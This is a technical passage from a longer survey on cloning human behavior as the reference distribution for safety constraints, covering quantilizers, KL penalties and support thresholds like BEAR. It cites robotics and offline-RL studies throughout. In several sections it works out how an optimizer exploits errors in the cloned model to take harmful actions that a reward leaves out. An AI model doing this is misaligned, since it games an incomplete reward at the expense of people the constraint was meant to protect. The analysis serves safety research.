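Wang and colleagues call the two-peaked case extreme "but not uncommon", and warn that pulling a policy towards such a clone is likely to make learning substantially worse. They are concerned about lost reward, but in the steering example the optimizer gets the highest reward available, and the only harm is the cost that the reward leaves out.

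### Models with several peaks

The simplest remedy is a mixture of Gaussians, where the network outputs a weight, a mean and a spread for each of several components. Two components can match the drivers exactly. But the engineer has to choose the number of components in advance, and a model that fits the peaks well can still put probability between them. In the last row of the table, the model is correct except for one percent of its probability, which it spreads as the wide Gaussian does. Its excess log loss is tiny, yet a 0.01-quantilizer built on it crashes 16 percent of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer crashes every time. The best of 1,000 samples is a crash about 79 percent of the time.

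Other models use a network to turn random noise into an action. A variational autoencoder does this in one pass. A diffusion model does it in many small steps, using a network that has learned to predict the noise mixed into recorded actions. Flow matching also works in steps. In training, it picks a point on the straight line between a random noise value x₀ and a recorded action x₁, and the network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from that point. To generate an action, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted directions.

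Wang and colleagues compared several of these models on artificial data with a known distribution. They drew 10,000 two-dimensional actions from four clusters, centered 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The single Gaussian covered all four with one broad hump. By the same calculation as for the drivers, such a fit puts about 22 percent of its probability within 0.4 of the origin, where there are practically no data. The variational autoencoder reproduced the four clusters but also gave high density to the space between them, and with some random seeds it left clusters out. A diffusion model with 50 steps recovered the distribution accurately, as far as plotted samples can show.

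Wang and colleagues then added a reward that was highest, on average, in the bottom cluster. BCQ, an offline method that adjusts samples from a variational autoencoder towards higher estimated reward, placed most of its actions at four diagonal positions where the autoencoder had put probability but the data had no actions. A method that penalized departures from a Gaussian clone could not converge on the bottom cluster. Their own method, Diffusion-QL, did. It trains a diffusion model on the sum of the ordinary cloning loss and a term that rewards high estimated value.

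Models that transform noise into actions inherently tend to fill gaps. The action changes continuously with the noise, so if some noise values produce −1 and others +1, the values between them must produce every action from −1 to +1, including 0. Suppose that moving the noise by one unit moves the action by at most L. The crash zone is 0.4 wide, so the noise that leads into it fills a band at least 0.4/L wide. If half the samples go to each side, this band lies in the middle of the noise distribution and has a probability of at least about 0.16/L. For L = 100, this bound is 0.0016, which equals the mixture's crash-zone probability in the table. To enter the crash zone as rarely as the drivers do, the network would need an L above 10¹⁴.

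Taking more steps makes a steeper map possible. For the drivers, one can work out what a flow model does when its training is perfect and only the number of steps is limited:

| Steps from noise to action | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.0002 |

With one step, the car always hits the tree. The starting noise carries no information about which action it was paired with in training, so the best prediction at the start points to the average action, which is 0. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect in Push-T, where a flow model's sampled paths run into the block when it takes few steps and go around the side when it takes more. The paper's own flow policies take nine steps. Wang and colleagues used five diffusion steps on their benchmarks to save computation, although in their four-cluster problem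 a two-step version still produced a few actions near regions without data. A few such actions hardly affect an average score, but a 0.01-quantilizer built on the five-step flow model in the table would crash about two times in three.

### Robots that learn from several people

Mandlekar and colleagues collected robomimic, a set of recordings of people operating simulated and real robot arms. For four of the simulated tasks, one experienced operator supplied 200 demonstrations, and six operators of varying skill supplied 50 each. Cloning worked worse on the larger, mixed set. In Square, where the arm must fit a square nut onto a rod, a plain clone succeeded in 78.7 percent of runs after learning from the expert and in 52.7 percent after learning from the six operators. The success rate of a clone with memory of recent steps fell from 84.0 to 78.0 percent. In Transport, where two arms pass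 a hammer between them, the success rate of the clone with memory fell from 71.3 to 65.3 percent.

The paper attributes the decline to both poorer and more varied demonstrations, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A second experiment tests the shape of the model more directly. The clones with memory normally output a mixture of five Gaussians. When Mandlekar and colleagues made them predict a single action instead, success fell on all the six-operator sets they tested, by as much as 58 percent in relative terms on Transport. A Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood also has a spread, which a single predicted action lacks, so the experiment shows that the mixture helped but not how much worse a single Gaussian would have done. Using 10 or 100 components instead of five made no significant difference.

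Two years later Chi and colleagues tested diffusion models on 15 tasks from robomimic and three other benchmarks. They reported success rates 46.9 percent higher on average than the best earlier methods. The largest gains came on tasks where people had several things to choose from. In Franka Kitchen, the mixture model with memory operated four or more objects in 34 percent of runs, and the two diffusion versions did so in 99 and 96 percent. On a real robot arm that had learned Push-T from 136 demonstrations, diffusion succeeded in 95 percent of runs and the best mixture model in 20 percent. The mixture model got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 runs, which Chi and colleagues attributed partly to pauses they had left in the data.

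On the six-operator Transport task, the diffusion model's advantage over the mixture model depends on how one picks the trained model. Averaged over the last ten saved versions, the mixture model succeeded in 20 percent of runs and the better diffusion model in 46 percent. With the best saved version of each, the rates were 62 and 68 percent. The choice of network also mattered a great deal. In a block-pushing task with scripted demonstrations, two diffusion models with the same training objective but different networks pushed both blocks to their targets in 11 and 94 percent of runs.

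### The dispute over what the peaks explain

Pan and colleagues argue that the field misread such results. They compared flow models with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Plain regression predicts one action per situation and minimizes the squared error. It came within five percent of flow on all but a handful of tasks. The exceptions were tasks that demanded high precision, such as inserting a hook into a base. Regression stayed within five percent on several tasks with a reputation for many-peaked data, including Push-T.

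Pan and colleagues ran three further tests for multiple peaks. First, they drew many actions from flow models in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as the point in Push-T where left and right are equivalent, and found a single cluster each time. Second, they replaced the model's sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples fell into separate peaks. Success went from 97 to 95 percent in Push-T, from 99 to 97 in Kitchen and from 80 to 76 in Tool-Hang, the hook task. Third, they rebuilt the Tool-Hang data using a deterministic policy as the demonstrator, so that no situation had more than one correct action. Flow still beat regression by 72 percent to 64, compared with 78 to 58 on the human data, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Multiple peaks may therefore explain part of the difference, and Pan and colleagues claim only that such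 peaks cannot explain all of it.

They also built a two-step policy that doesn't fit a distribution, and it roughly matched the flow models. They argue that generative policies succeed because they refine an action in several supervised steps and are trained with noise. Recent papers still give the older explanation. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) states that cloning averages over peaks, which leads to "suboptimal or unsafe behaviors", and *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the adoption of generative policies to the many peaks in human demonstrations.

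In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan and colleagues attribute the missing peaks to sparse data, not to people having only one way of acting. A robot's observations have so many dimensions, and the demonstrations are so few, that the data seldom contain two conflicting actions in nearly the same situation. When they drew data that had two peaks in one situation, regression predicted the middle, while flow learned both peaks. With sparse data, both kinds of model learn to switch quickly from one behavior to the other as the situation changes. In Kitchen, regression produced about as many different task orders as flow did.

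A driving policy of this kind would go left of the tree in some conditions and right in others that differ only trivially. It would rarely crash, but if it is deterministic and continuous, it must drive straight ahead in some conditions between the two. It is closer to the model that keeps one peak than to the wide Gaussian. The wide Gaussian may therefore be a less common failure on sparse records than the steering example suggests. That failure becomes more likely when a record has many entries for nearly the same situation, or when the network is too smooth to switch quickly.

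### Success rates and probabilities

Pan and colleagues note that a controller needs only one action that works, whereas a generator of text or images should reproduce the whole distribution. A cost bound also requires the whole distribution, because it depends on how often people take each action. If a policy that never fits a distribution can match the success rates of flow models, those success rates are not evidence that the flow models estimate the probabilities correctly.

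In one of robomimic's smaller datasets, a single operator started from each of 100 positions twice, once placing a can in the bin and once deliberately tossing it outside. A faithful clone would succeed about half the time. Plain cloning scored 64 percent, cloning with memory 70, and a method that also estimates the value of outcomes 75. But Mandlekar and colleagues report the best of about 40 evaluations of 50 runs each, and with that procedure chance alone would raise a true rate of 50 percent to about 65. Plain cloning may therefore be the most faithful of the three methods, although the benchmark ranks it last because it succeeded least often.

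No one seems to have checked the probabilities of these robot policies directly. Chi and colleagues show a diffusion policy in Push-T that goes left and right about equally often, but no demonstration covers the position it starts from, so there is no human frequency to compare it with. In the symmetric position that Pan and colleagues examined, all of their model's paths went to one side. Either result could be closer to what people would do there.

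Many of these models also lack a density that is easy to use. A diffusion model learns the gradient of the log density, which does not depend on the normalizing constant. Chi and colleagues count this as an advantage because the constant is hard to compute. But close to either of the drivers' lines, the gradient is almost the same whether half of all drivers take that line or one in ten, so the model can learn the relative size of well-separated peaks only from heavily noised examples, in which the peaks overlap. Best-of-k selection works without a density, but a KL penalty or a cap on the density ratio requires the value of β̂(a). Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the cloning loss as the penalty. This keeps their policy near the data on average but does not limit how much more often it takes any particular action than the behavior policy does.

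*Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) lists computable likelihoods, expressiveness and fast sampling as the three requirements for a useful class of policies, and cautions that a more expressive class may need more data to fit. Normalizing flows are invertible networks with an exact density. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) trains them on three of robomimic's six-operator tasks, with 900 demonstrations in total. An engineer could cap the density ratio relative to such a model. But a normalizing flow is also a continuous map from noise, so the lower bound of 0.16/L on how much it leaks into the crash zone still applies.

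Since 2025, much of the work that ties an optimizer to recorded behavior has used flow models as the clone. In Flow Q-learning, as *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes it, training penalizes the policy for departing from a flow model that imitates the record. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a similar clone and notes that the clone matches the unknown source of the data only up to errors from finite samples and imperfect training. These methods avoid the wide Gaussian's failure, but some reintroduce the gap problem for speed. *Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a many-step flow model as a reference but chooses actions with a separate network that turns noise into an action in a single pass, so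 the steepness of that network limits how sharply it can separate two peaks.

The reference model in that method is also "value-aware", meaning it favors recorded actions with high estimated value, and *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) does the same. This makes sense for raising reward, but it is a problem for a cost bound because the base distribution no longer estimates β, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

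## Behavior models with the wrong confidence

A model family with the right number of peaks can still give the wrong probabilities. A cloned policy is calibrated if, in each situation, its probability for each action matches how often people take that action. Statisticians often use a weaker test that averages over situations. Under this test, an action should occur in about 5 percent of all the cases where the model gave it a 5 percent chance. Passing this test isn't enough for a cost bound. Suppose drivers brake hard in 5 percent of recorded moments, nearly always at red lights and almost never on an open motorway. A clone that ignores the situation and always gives hard braking a 5 percent chance passes the averaged test, but a 0.05-quantilizer built on it could brake hard on the motorway every time.

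Calibration can fail in situations the record covers well, where the clone's actions may vary too much or too little. It can also fail in situations the record does not cover, where the clone may assign most of its probability to a few actions that no data support.

### The wrong spread in familiar situations

Suppose people's actions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the clone is a Gaussian with the correct mean. A narrow clone with standard deviation 0.8 makes no action more than 1.25 times as likely as it is among people, so the cost bound loosens by at most a quarter. A wide clone with standard deviation 1.25 makes actions more than five units from the mean 110 times as likely, and the density ratio grows without limit further out. Maximum likelihood would select the wide clone, though it is more dangerous, because its excess log loss is 0.043 nats, compared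 with 0.058 for the narrow one.

*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured calibration on hospital records of patients with sepsis. The clones predicted which of 25 combinations of drug doses a doctor would choose. The doctors' true probabilities are unknown, so for each of 500 test situations the researchers found physiologically similar cases in held-out data and counted the treatments doctors had chosen. For the least severe cases, the average total variation distance from these counts was 0.213 for a neural network and 0.129 for a nearest-neighbor model, which also counts treatments in similar recorded cases. For the most severe and rarest cases, the distances were 0.426 and 0.199. In some cases, the network put most of its probability on one treatment when doctors had chosen a variety of treatments.

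The test favors nearest-neighbor models because it uses similar cases as the ground truth. Even a perfect model would not score zero against a limited number of neighbors, so the distances are more useful for comparing models than as absolute errors. Even the smallest distance, 0.129, would make the total variation bound uninformative for a 0.1-quantilizer if it were treated as an absolute error.

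### Variance that collapses away from the demonstrations

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied unfamiliar situations in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their agent starts with a few expert demonstrations and then learns by trial and error, with a KL penalty for departing from a clone of the expert. The clone is a Gaussian whose mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² come from a neural network fitted by maximum likelihood.

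One task was to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand, starting from 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. Rudner and colleagues plotted the clone's variance over a two-dimensional projection of the possible situations. The variance was small along the demonstrated paths and fell to nearly zero away from them, although the clone had less information there. The variance also kept falling during training. The likelihood depends only on recorded situations, so the training objective doesn't reward high variance elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network's limited capacity, which training uses to fit the demonstrations.

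For a single action dimension, the KL penalty between an optimized Gaussian policy with mean μ and variance σ² and the clone is

KL(π‖β̂) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Its slope with respect to μ is (μ − μ₀)/σ₀², so for a given disagreement between the means, the pull toward the clone's mean grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². For a policy with variance 0.01 and a mean 0.5 away from the clone's, the formulas give:

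| Clone's variance σ₀² | KL penalty (nats) | Pull toward the clone's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 500 |

Rudner and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training: as σ₀² approaches zero, the gradient that updates the policy grows without limit.

They then used simulated walking robots to test the effect of the variance alone. They fixed the clone's mean at a function that achieves 60 percent of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every situation. As the variance decreased, the penalties and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and the robots' returns stagnated or collapsed. Values below 0.001 caused arithmetic overflow.

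### Attempts to restore the spread

Several standard remedies did not fix the collapse. An entropy bonus, which rewards the clone for spreading its probability, raised the variance somewhat, but the variance was still higher near the demonstrations than away from them, except in isolated areas. Penalizing large network weights did not correct this pattern, and too strong a penalty made the clone fit the demonstrations poorly. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the pull toward its center grows only as 1/σ₀, but agents trained with it learned nothing useful on the door task. Ensembles, which train several networks and add their disagreement to the variance, still collapsed in some regions.

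The remedy that worked was a Gaussian process, which predicts an action from its similarity to recorded situations. In the simplest case, there is one recorded situation with action a₁, and the prior has mean zero and variance v. If a new situation has similarity r to the recorded one (between 0 and 1), the prediction has mean r·a₁ and variance v(1 − r²). The variance therefore rises with distance from the data. It is about 2 percent of v at r = 0.99 and all of v at r = 0.

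With this clone, the agent reached a stable 90 percent success rate on the door task within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of what the best earlier method needed. To check that the variance was responsible, Rudner and colleagues gave several clones the same mean, which alone succeeds about 80 percent of the time, and varied only how they computed the variance. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained agent succeeded nearly every time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the penalty for leaving the clone produced an agent that succeeded at most 20 percent of the time, far less often than the clone itself, and later got worse. With 15,000 recorded steps, using the Gaussian process increased the time for an epoch of training from 12 seconds to 47.

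Rudner and colleagues call the Gaussian process well calibrated because its variance is small near the demonstrations and large elsewhere. They do not compare its probabilities with how often the demonstrators took each action. Once its settings are fixed, its variance depends only on which situations the demonstrations include, not on how much the demonstrators' actions varied in them. Its distribution over actions also has only one peak in each situation.

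### A small penalty around the wrong action

A confident clone with the wrong mean is dangerous even if training runs smoothly. Suppose a branch has fallen in the middle of a road, and no recorded driver met one. People would pass it 0.8 meters to one side of the center line, with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. The clone's mean is the center line, as on any other stretch, and its variance is 0.001 square meters. A policy that copies the clone hits the branch with a KL penalty of zero, while one that copies what people would do has a penalty of 323 nats. Even if the measured reward includes a collision penalty, the optimizer will avoid the branch only if that penalty is larger than the KL penalty for going around it.

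The policy that hits the branch diverges from people by about 33 nats, but an engineer who monitors KL(π‖β̂) sees zero. Tightening the penalty brings the policy closer to an action that no demonstrator would choose. Rudner and colleagues show a similar case in the door task, where the maximum-likelihood clone produced a "confident but incorrect trajectory" when given a goal it had not seen.

A floor on the variance limits the penalty but does not change the clone's mean. With a floor of 0.01, the policy that copies people still has a penalty of 32 nats. The penalty is smallest, at about 2 nats, when the clone's standard deviation is about 0.8. But a floor that high would also apply on ordinary stretches of road, where people stay near the center line with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clone would stray more than half a meter from the line 53 percent of the time, compared with about 6 times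 in 10 million for people. In Rudner and colleagues' experiments, neural-network variances failed on the door task even with a floor of about 0.01, so a floor that low is not enough for learning.

A Gaussian process can make narrow predictions on ordinary stretches and wide ones at the branch. This solves the training problem, because the penalty no longer prevents the agent from learning to steer around the branch, but it does not restore the cost bound. Suppose a car hits the branch if it passes within 0.4 meters of the center line, which people would do about 3 times in 100,000. A clone centered on the line with a standard deviation of 0.8 meters hits it 38 percent of the time. If the measured reward favors driving straight and leaves out the collision, a 0.1-quantilizer built on this clone hits the branch every time. Rudner and colleagues consider the high variance an advantage because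 it encourages exploration, but a density constraint is meant to keep the agent from exploring actions that people avoid. High variance protects people only if the system responds to it by stopping or asking for help.

### Estimated probabilities in evaluation

Some research on estimated behavior policies seems to support the opposite conclusion. Off-policy evaluation uses a record of one policy's behavior to estimate how well another policy would do. Its basic method, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded reward by the density ratio π(a)/β(a), so that actions π takes more often than β does count for more. For a sequence of decisions, it multiplies together the ratios from all the steps. When β is unknown, analysts use the estimate β̂ instead.

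Errors in β̂ can greatly distort the estimated value. In a simulated navigation task with five actions and 15 steps, Raghu and colleagues found that an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimate by more than 50 percent. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In its example, the demonstrators choose between two actions at random. If the clone underestimates the probability of the same action by 5 percent at every step, the estimated value is 13 times too high after 50 steps. On the sepsis data, Raghu and colleagues' better-calibrated nearest-neighbor model gave a mean squared error of 2.48 in one comparison, against 4.04 for the neural network. When they used a doubly robust method, which also predicts rewards with a separate model, the choice of clone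 made almost no difference.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that an estimate of the behavior policy β often gives more accurate results than the true β, provided that the estimate comes from the same data as the rewards. Suppose demonstrators choose between A and B with equal probability, A always gives a reward of 1, and we want the value of always choosing A, which is 1. By chance, the record contains A 60 times in 100. Dividing by the true probability gives an estimate of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, while dividing by the recorded frequency gives the correct value, 0.60/0.60 = 1. Using the frequency from a separate record, in which A occurred 45 times in 100, would give 0.60/0.45 ≈ 1.33. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, estimates of β from separate data were likewise less accurate than the true β in small samples,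 and approached its accuracy as the data grew.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain why. Dividing by the recorded frequencies turns the estimate into the average recorded reward of each action, weighted by how often π takes it. This removes the noise caused by how often each action happened to come up and makes the estimate equivalent to a doubly robust one. With more than one step, the variance falls in large samples, but the estimate becomes biased in small ones. Their upper bound on this bias contains the factor C²ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and C is a cap on the density ratios. For C = 2 and T = 15, the factor is about a billion. Their main theorems also assume that the model family contains the true behavior policy and that every model in it gives every action some minimum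 probability.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies weights that compare how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Calibrating these weights after fitting reduced the average error in estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a standard set of offline learning tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

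### When an optimizer uses the errors

The improvement that Hanna and colleagues found depends on sampling errors in β̂ that match those in the recorded rewards. Importance sampling uses β̂(a) only for recorded actions, since only those have rewards to reweight, but a density constraint evaluates it for any action the optimizer proposes. If that action was never taken, it has no recorded reward whose sampling error could cancel the error in β̂.

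In evaluation, someone has also usually chosen the policy without looking at the errors. Suppose an engineer evaluates 100 equally good policies, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Each evaluation is unbiased, but the highest-scoring policy will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. An optimizer compares far more than 100 policies.

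In a sequence of decisions, an optimizer can also steer toward situations where the clone is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common situations, and in each one people take a harmful but high-scoring shortcut once in a million times. The clone matches people in 999 of the situations but gives the shortcut a 50 percent probability in the last. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses whole courses of action, including which situation to enter, takes the shortcut about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent if it used the true distribution. If the constraint covers only the actions within each situation, and not the choice of situation, a cap of 2 on the density ratio lets the optimizer enter the last situation and take the shortcut every time.

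Errors in the other situations cannot compensate for this one. The clone's overstatement adds 0.0005 to the overall probability of the shortcut. Understating that probability in every other situation could subtract at most 0.000001, because no probability can fall below zero. When harm is rare, the errors that matter for a cost bound are almost certain to skew toward overstatement.

### Widening the clone on purpose

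Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study the opposite problem, a clone too narrow for later training to improve. They want β̂(a|s) ≥ γβ(a|s) for every action in every situation, so that finding any action a demonstrator might take requires at most about 1/γ times as many samples from the clone as from the demonstrator. A safety bound needs the reverse inequality, β̂ ≤ ρβ. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that plain cloning can fail their condition because it assigns zero probability to actions missing from the demonstrations. In some tasks, no policy restricted to the remaining actions performs as well as the demonstrator.

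They propose averaging over all the policies that could have produced the record, weighted by how plausible the record makes each one. If every policy is equally plausible beforehand, this amounts to adding one to every action's count, as *Demonstration-Regularized RL* does. They then mix a small share of this average into the plain clone. They prove that the mixture keeps the plain clone's performance guarantee and achieves a γ of about 1/(A + H) for rare actions, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. They also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can achieve a much better γ.

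The small share matters for safety. In the earlier example with 100 actions and 1,000 records, adding one to every count made a 0.01-quantilizer take a disastrous action 9 percent of the time, even though nobody had taken that action. If episodes have at most 100 steps, the share in the theorem is 1 percent, and the 9 percent falls to 0.09 percent. The small share does not help in situations missing from the record, because there the plain clone also gives every action the same probability.

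For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues train an ensemble on resampled versions of the record and add noise to the recorded actions wherever the ensemble members disagree. A diffusion model then learns from the noisy actions. On 16 simulated household tasks, this clone succeeded in 23.5 percent of runs, about as often as a plain clone at 22.2 percent. Selecting the best of several sampled actions with a value estimate learned from 2,000 trial runs raised the rate to 63.4 percent for this clone and 36.3 percent for the plain one. Adding equal noise to all recorded actions gave 47.6 percent. In a separate test, the gain came from sampling a wider range of actions during selection, which can also let a harmful action into a quantilizer's top fraction. Because the method adds noise only at recorded situations, how widely the clone spreads its actions elsewhere depends on how the network generalizes.

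The expected harm of the average over plausible policies equals the average of those policies' expected harms, so a quantilizer built on it has an expected harm of at most 1/q times what one should expect of people, given the record and the prior. But under a uniform prior, a disastrous action is as likely to be a human habit as any other action until the records give evidence against it. This contradicts the premise that people rarely do serious harm. In a situation with no records, it makes the expected harm of people the same as that of someone acting at random.

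## BEAR: a support constraint that still needed a behavior model

A support constraint seems to require less of the cloned policy than a density constraint does, because the policy only has to identify which actions people take with some minimum frequency, not how often they take each one. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* to build an offline reinforcement learning method called BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). Their theory constrains the optimizer relative to the true behavior policy, but their program uses a fitted Gaussian in its place.

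### Value estimates for actions nobody took

Many offline methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. Each further step into the future counts for less by a factor γ, often 0.99. Training takes a recorded step, in which action a earned reward r and led to a new situation s′, and moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

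The maximum runs over every possible action a′, including those that nobody took in s′. The Q-network has learned only from recorded actions, so its values for other actions may be far off, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Suppose the best recorded action in s′ is worth 10, and the network assigns 30 to an unrecorded action that is really worth 2. The update then uses 30 as the value of s′, and later updates pass the error back to the steps that lead there. An agent that could act would discover the mistake by trying the action, but an offline agent can't try it.

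Kumar and colleagues write this as an inequality in which the error after each round of training is at most the new fitting error plus γ times the largest expected error from the previous round. At γ = 0.99, a fitting error that recurs in every round can grow a hundredfold. They also show the effect in practice by training Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that normally learns by trial and error, on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its real returns were negative while its value estimates became enormous, and more recordings did not fix this.

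A quantilizer restricts its actions because the reward itself may be wrong, whereas BEAR does so because estimates of a correct reward may be wrong. Both restrictions depend on knowing what the demonstrators do.

### The policy set and its two theorems

BEAR's theory replaces the maximum over all actions with a maximum over a restricted set of policies:

Π_ε = {π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) < ε}.

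A policy in this set may use any action that the demonstrators take with probability at least ε, as often as it likes. Theorem 4.1 applies to any restricted set Π and bounds how far the learned policy ends up from the best possible reward:

shortfall ≤ γ · C(Π) · δ/(1 − γ)² + α(Π)/(1 − γ).

δ is the largest expected fitting error under any policy in Π, averaged over recorded situations. The suboptimality constant α(Π) is the most that one update can lose because the best action lies outside Π. The concentrability coefficient C(Π) measures how much more often policies in Π can reach some situation than it appears in the recordings. It equals 1 if Π contains only the policy that produced the data, and can be infinite.

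Lowering ε admits more policies, so α falls and C rises. Theorem 4.2 limits the rise:

C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) · (1 + γ(1 − ε)/((1 − γ)f(ε))),

where f(ε) is how often the demonstrators reach the rarest situation that any policy in Π_ε can reach. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, C(β) = 1 and a rarest situation that makes up one in a thousand, the limit on C is about 89,000. The first theorem multiplies this by another 9,900, so even an average fitting error of one millionth of a point allows a shortfall of about 880 points. If no step earns more than one point, the total discounted reward can never exceed 100.

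In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), Liu, Agarwal and colleagues criticize f(ε) as an uncontrolled term and note that the theorems require a finite number of situations. They also show a small problem where the tabular version of BEAR often fails. The threshold tests only how frequent an action is within its situation, so if a situation was visited once, the one action recorded there passes easily.

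BEAR's two theorems define the policy set with the true β and include no term for errors in estimating it. Liu and colleagues include such a term. Their method admits a situation-action pair only if its estimated overall frequency is at least b. The total variation error ε_μ of that estimate adds 6UV·ε_μ/(b(1 − γ)³) to the shortfall, where V is the largest possible value and U limits how concentrated any policy's visits can be. With U = 1, b = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the term stays below V only if the error is under about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. This bound, like the quantilizer's, divides the estimation error by the threshold. All of these theorems limit lost reward, but not harm that the reward omits.

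### A support threshold as a cap on the density ratio

With a finite list of actions, a support threshold does imply a cost bound. If a policy in Π_ε ever takes action a, then β(a) ≥ ε. Since π(a) cannot exceed 1, the density ratio π(a)/β(a) is at most 1/ε, and

E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c]/ε.

This is the bound of an ε-quantilizer, and the threshold is the stricter rule. On the trading desk from the first section, a threshold of 10 percent leaves only the harmless options, the index fund and individual shares, whereas the 0.1-quantilizer places the giant orders one time in ten. The threshold does worse when people have many acceptable options. If they use 1,000 phrasings equally often, a threshold above 0.001 rules out all of them, and a threshold of 0.001 only guarantees a factor of 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer would keep the best hundred phrasings and guarantee a factor of 10.

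If the threshold is applied to the clone, and β̂ errs by at most η on any action, every action that passes has a true probability of at least ε − η, and the multiple becomes 1/(ε − η). With ε = 0.05, the multiple is 20 for a perfect clone, 25 for η = 0.01 and 100 for η = 0.04. At η = 0.05 there is no bound, because an action that people never take can pass.

Below that point, the threshold copes with errors much better than a quantilizer does. Take the earlier disaster example, in which people's expected cost is 10⁻⁶ and no action costs more than 1. Solving the same two-outcome inequality for the rarest action that can pass gives these bounds on the optimized policy's expected cost:

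| Excess log loss of the clone (nats) | 0.01-quantilizer | Support threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.00017 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.17 |

The threshold completely excludes a disastrous action to which the clone wrongly assigns a probability of 0.1 percent. Errors in the estimated probabilities of common actions also don't change which actions are allowed, so an action with a true probability of 60 percent is still allowed if the clone estimates it at 20 percent.

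If the clone overestimates a harmful action's probability enough to push it past the threshold, expected harm rises more under a support constraint than under a quantilizer. On the trading desk, 1 percent of employees place the giant orders, but the clone puts the share at 3 percent. A 2 percent threshold on the true distribution would exclude the orders, and the expected harm would be 0. With the clone, the orders pass the threshold and the optimizer places them every time, for a harm of 100. The same error raises a 0.02-quantilizer's expected harm from 50 to 100. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they designed a penalty that is zero inside the support and constant outside it. Estimation errors near the boundary switch the whole penalty on or off, so they replaced the variational autoencoder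 used in earlier work with a diffusion model and smoothed the step.

Over a sequence of H decisions, the caps multiply to (1/ε)^H, as they do for a quantilizer applied to each decision separately. Kumar (2019), in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*, argues for support constraints using the example of a row of positions between a start and a goal, where the recorded agent moves the wrong way 90 percent of the time. If the goal is ten steps away, the recorded agent goes straight there about once in ten billion attempts. A policy that has to match the recorded frequencies almost never reaches the goal when the row is long, while a support constraint allows it to go straight there every time. This is a great improvement if the goal is good, but the constraint also allows the policy to carry out any harmful ten-step plan within the support every time.

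With continuous actions, even a perfect β gives no cap, because the threshold applies to a density instead of a probability. Suppose the drivers from the tree example would damage the car by passing through a strip one millimeter wide on the right-hand line, where their density is about 2 per meter. They hit the strip 0.2 percent of the time. The density there is far above any reasonable threshold, so the constraint lets a policy drive through the strip every time, 500 times as often as people do. Halving the strip's width doubles the multiple. Limiting the policy's own density to M would restore a cap of M/ε, but a deterministic policy has no such limit.

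Errors in the shape of the estimated density are even worse. A single-peaked Gaussian fitted to those drivers has its highest density at the tree, so any threshold that excludes the tree also excludes both lines.

### Matching supports with a few samples

BEAR does not apply a density threshold in practice. Kumar and colleagues looked for a constraint that they could compute from samples and chose the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Draw n actions x from the policy and m actions y from the demonstrators, and let k(x, y) be a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical actions and falls with distance. Then

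MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′).

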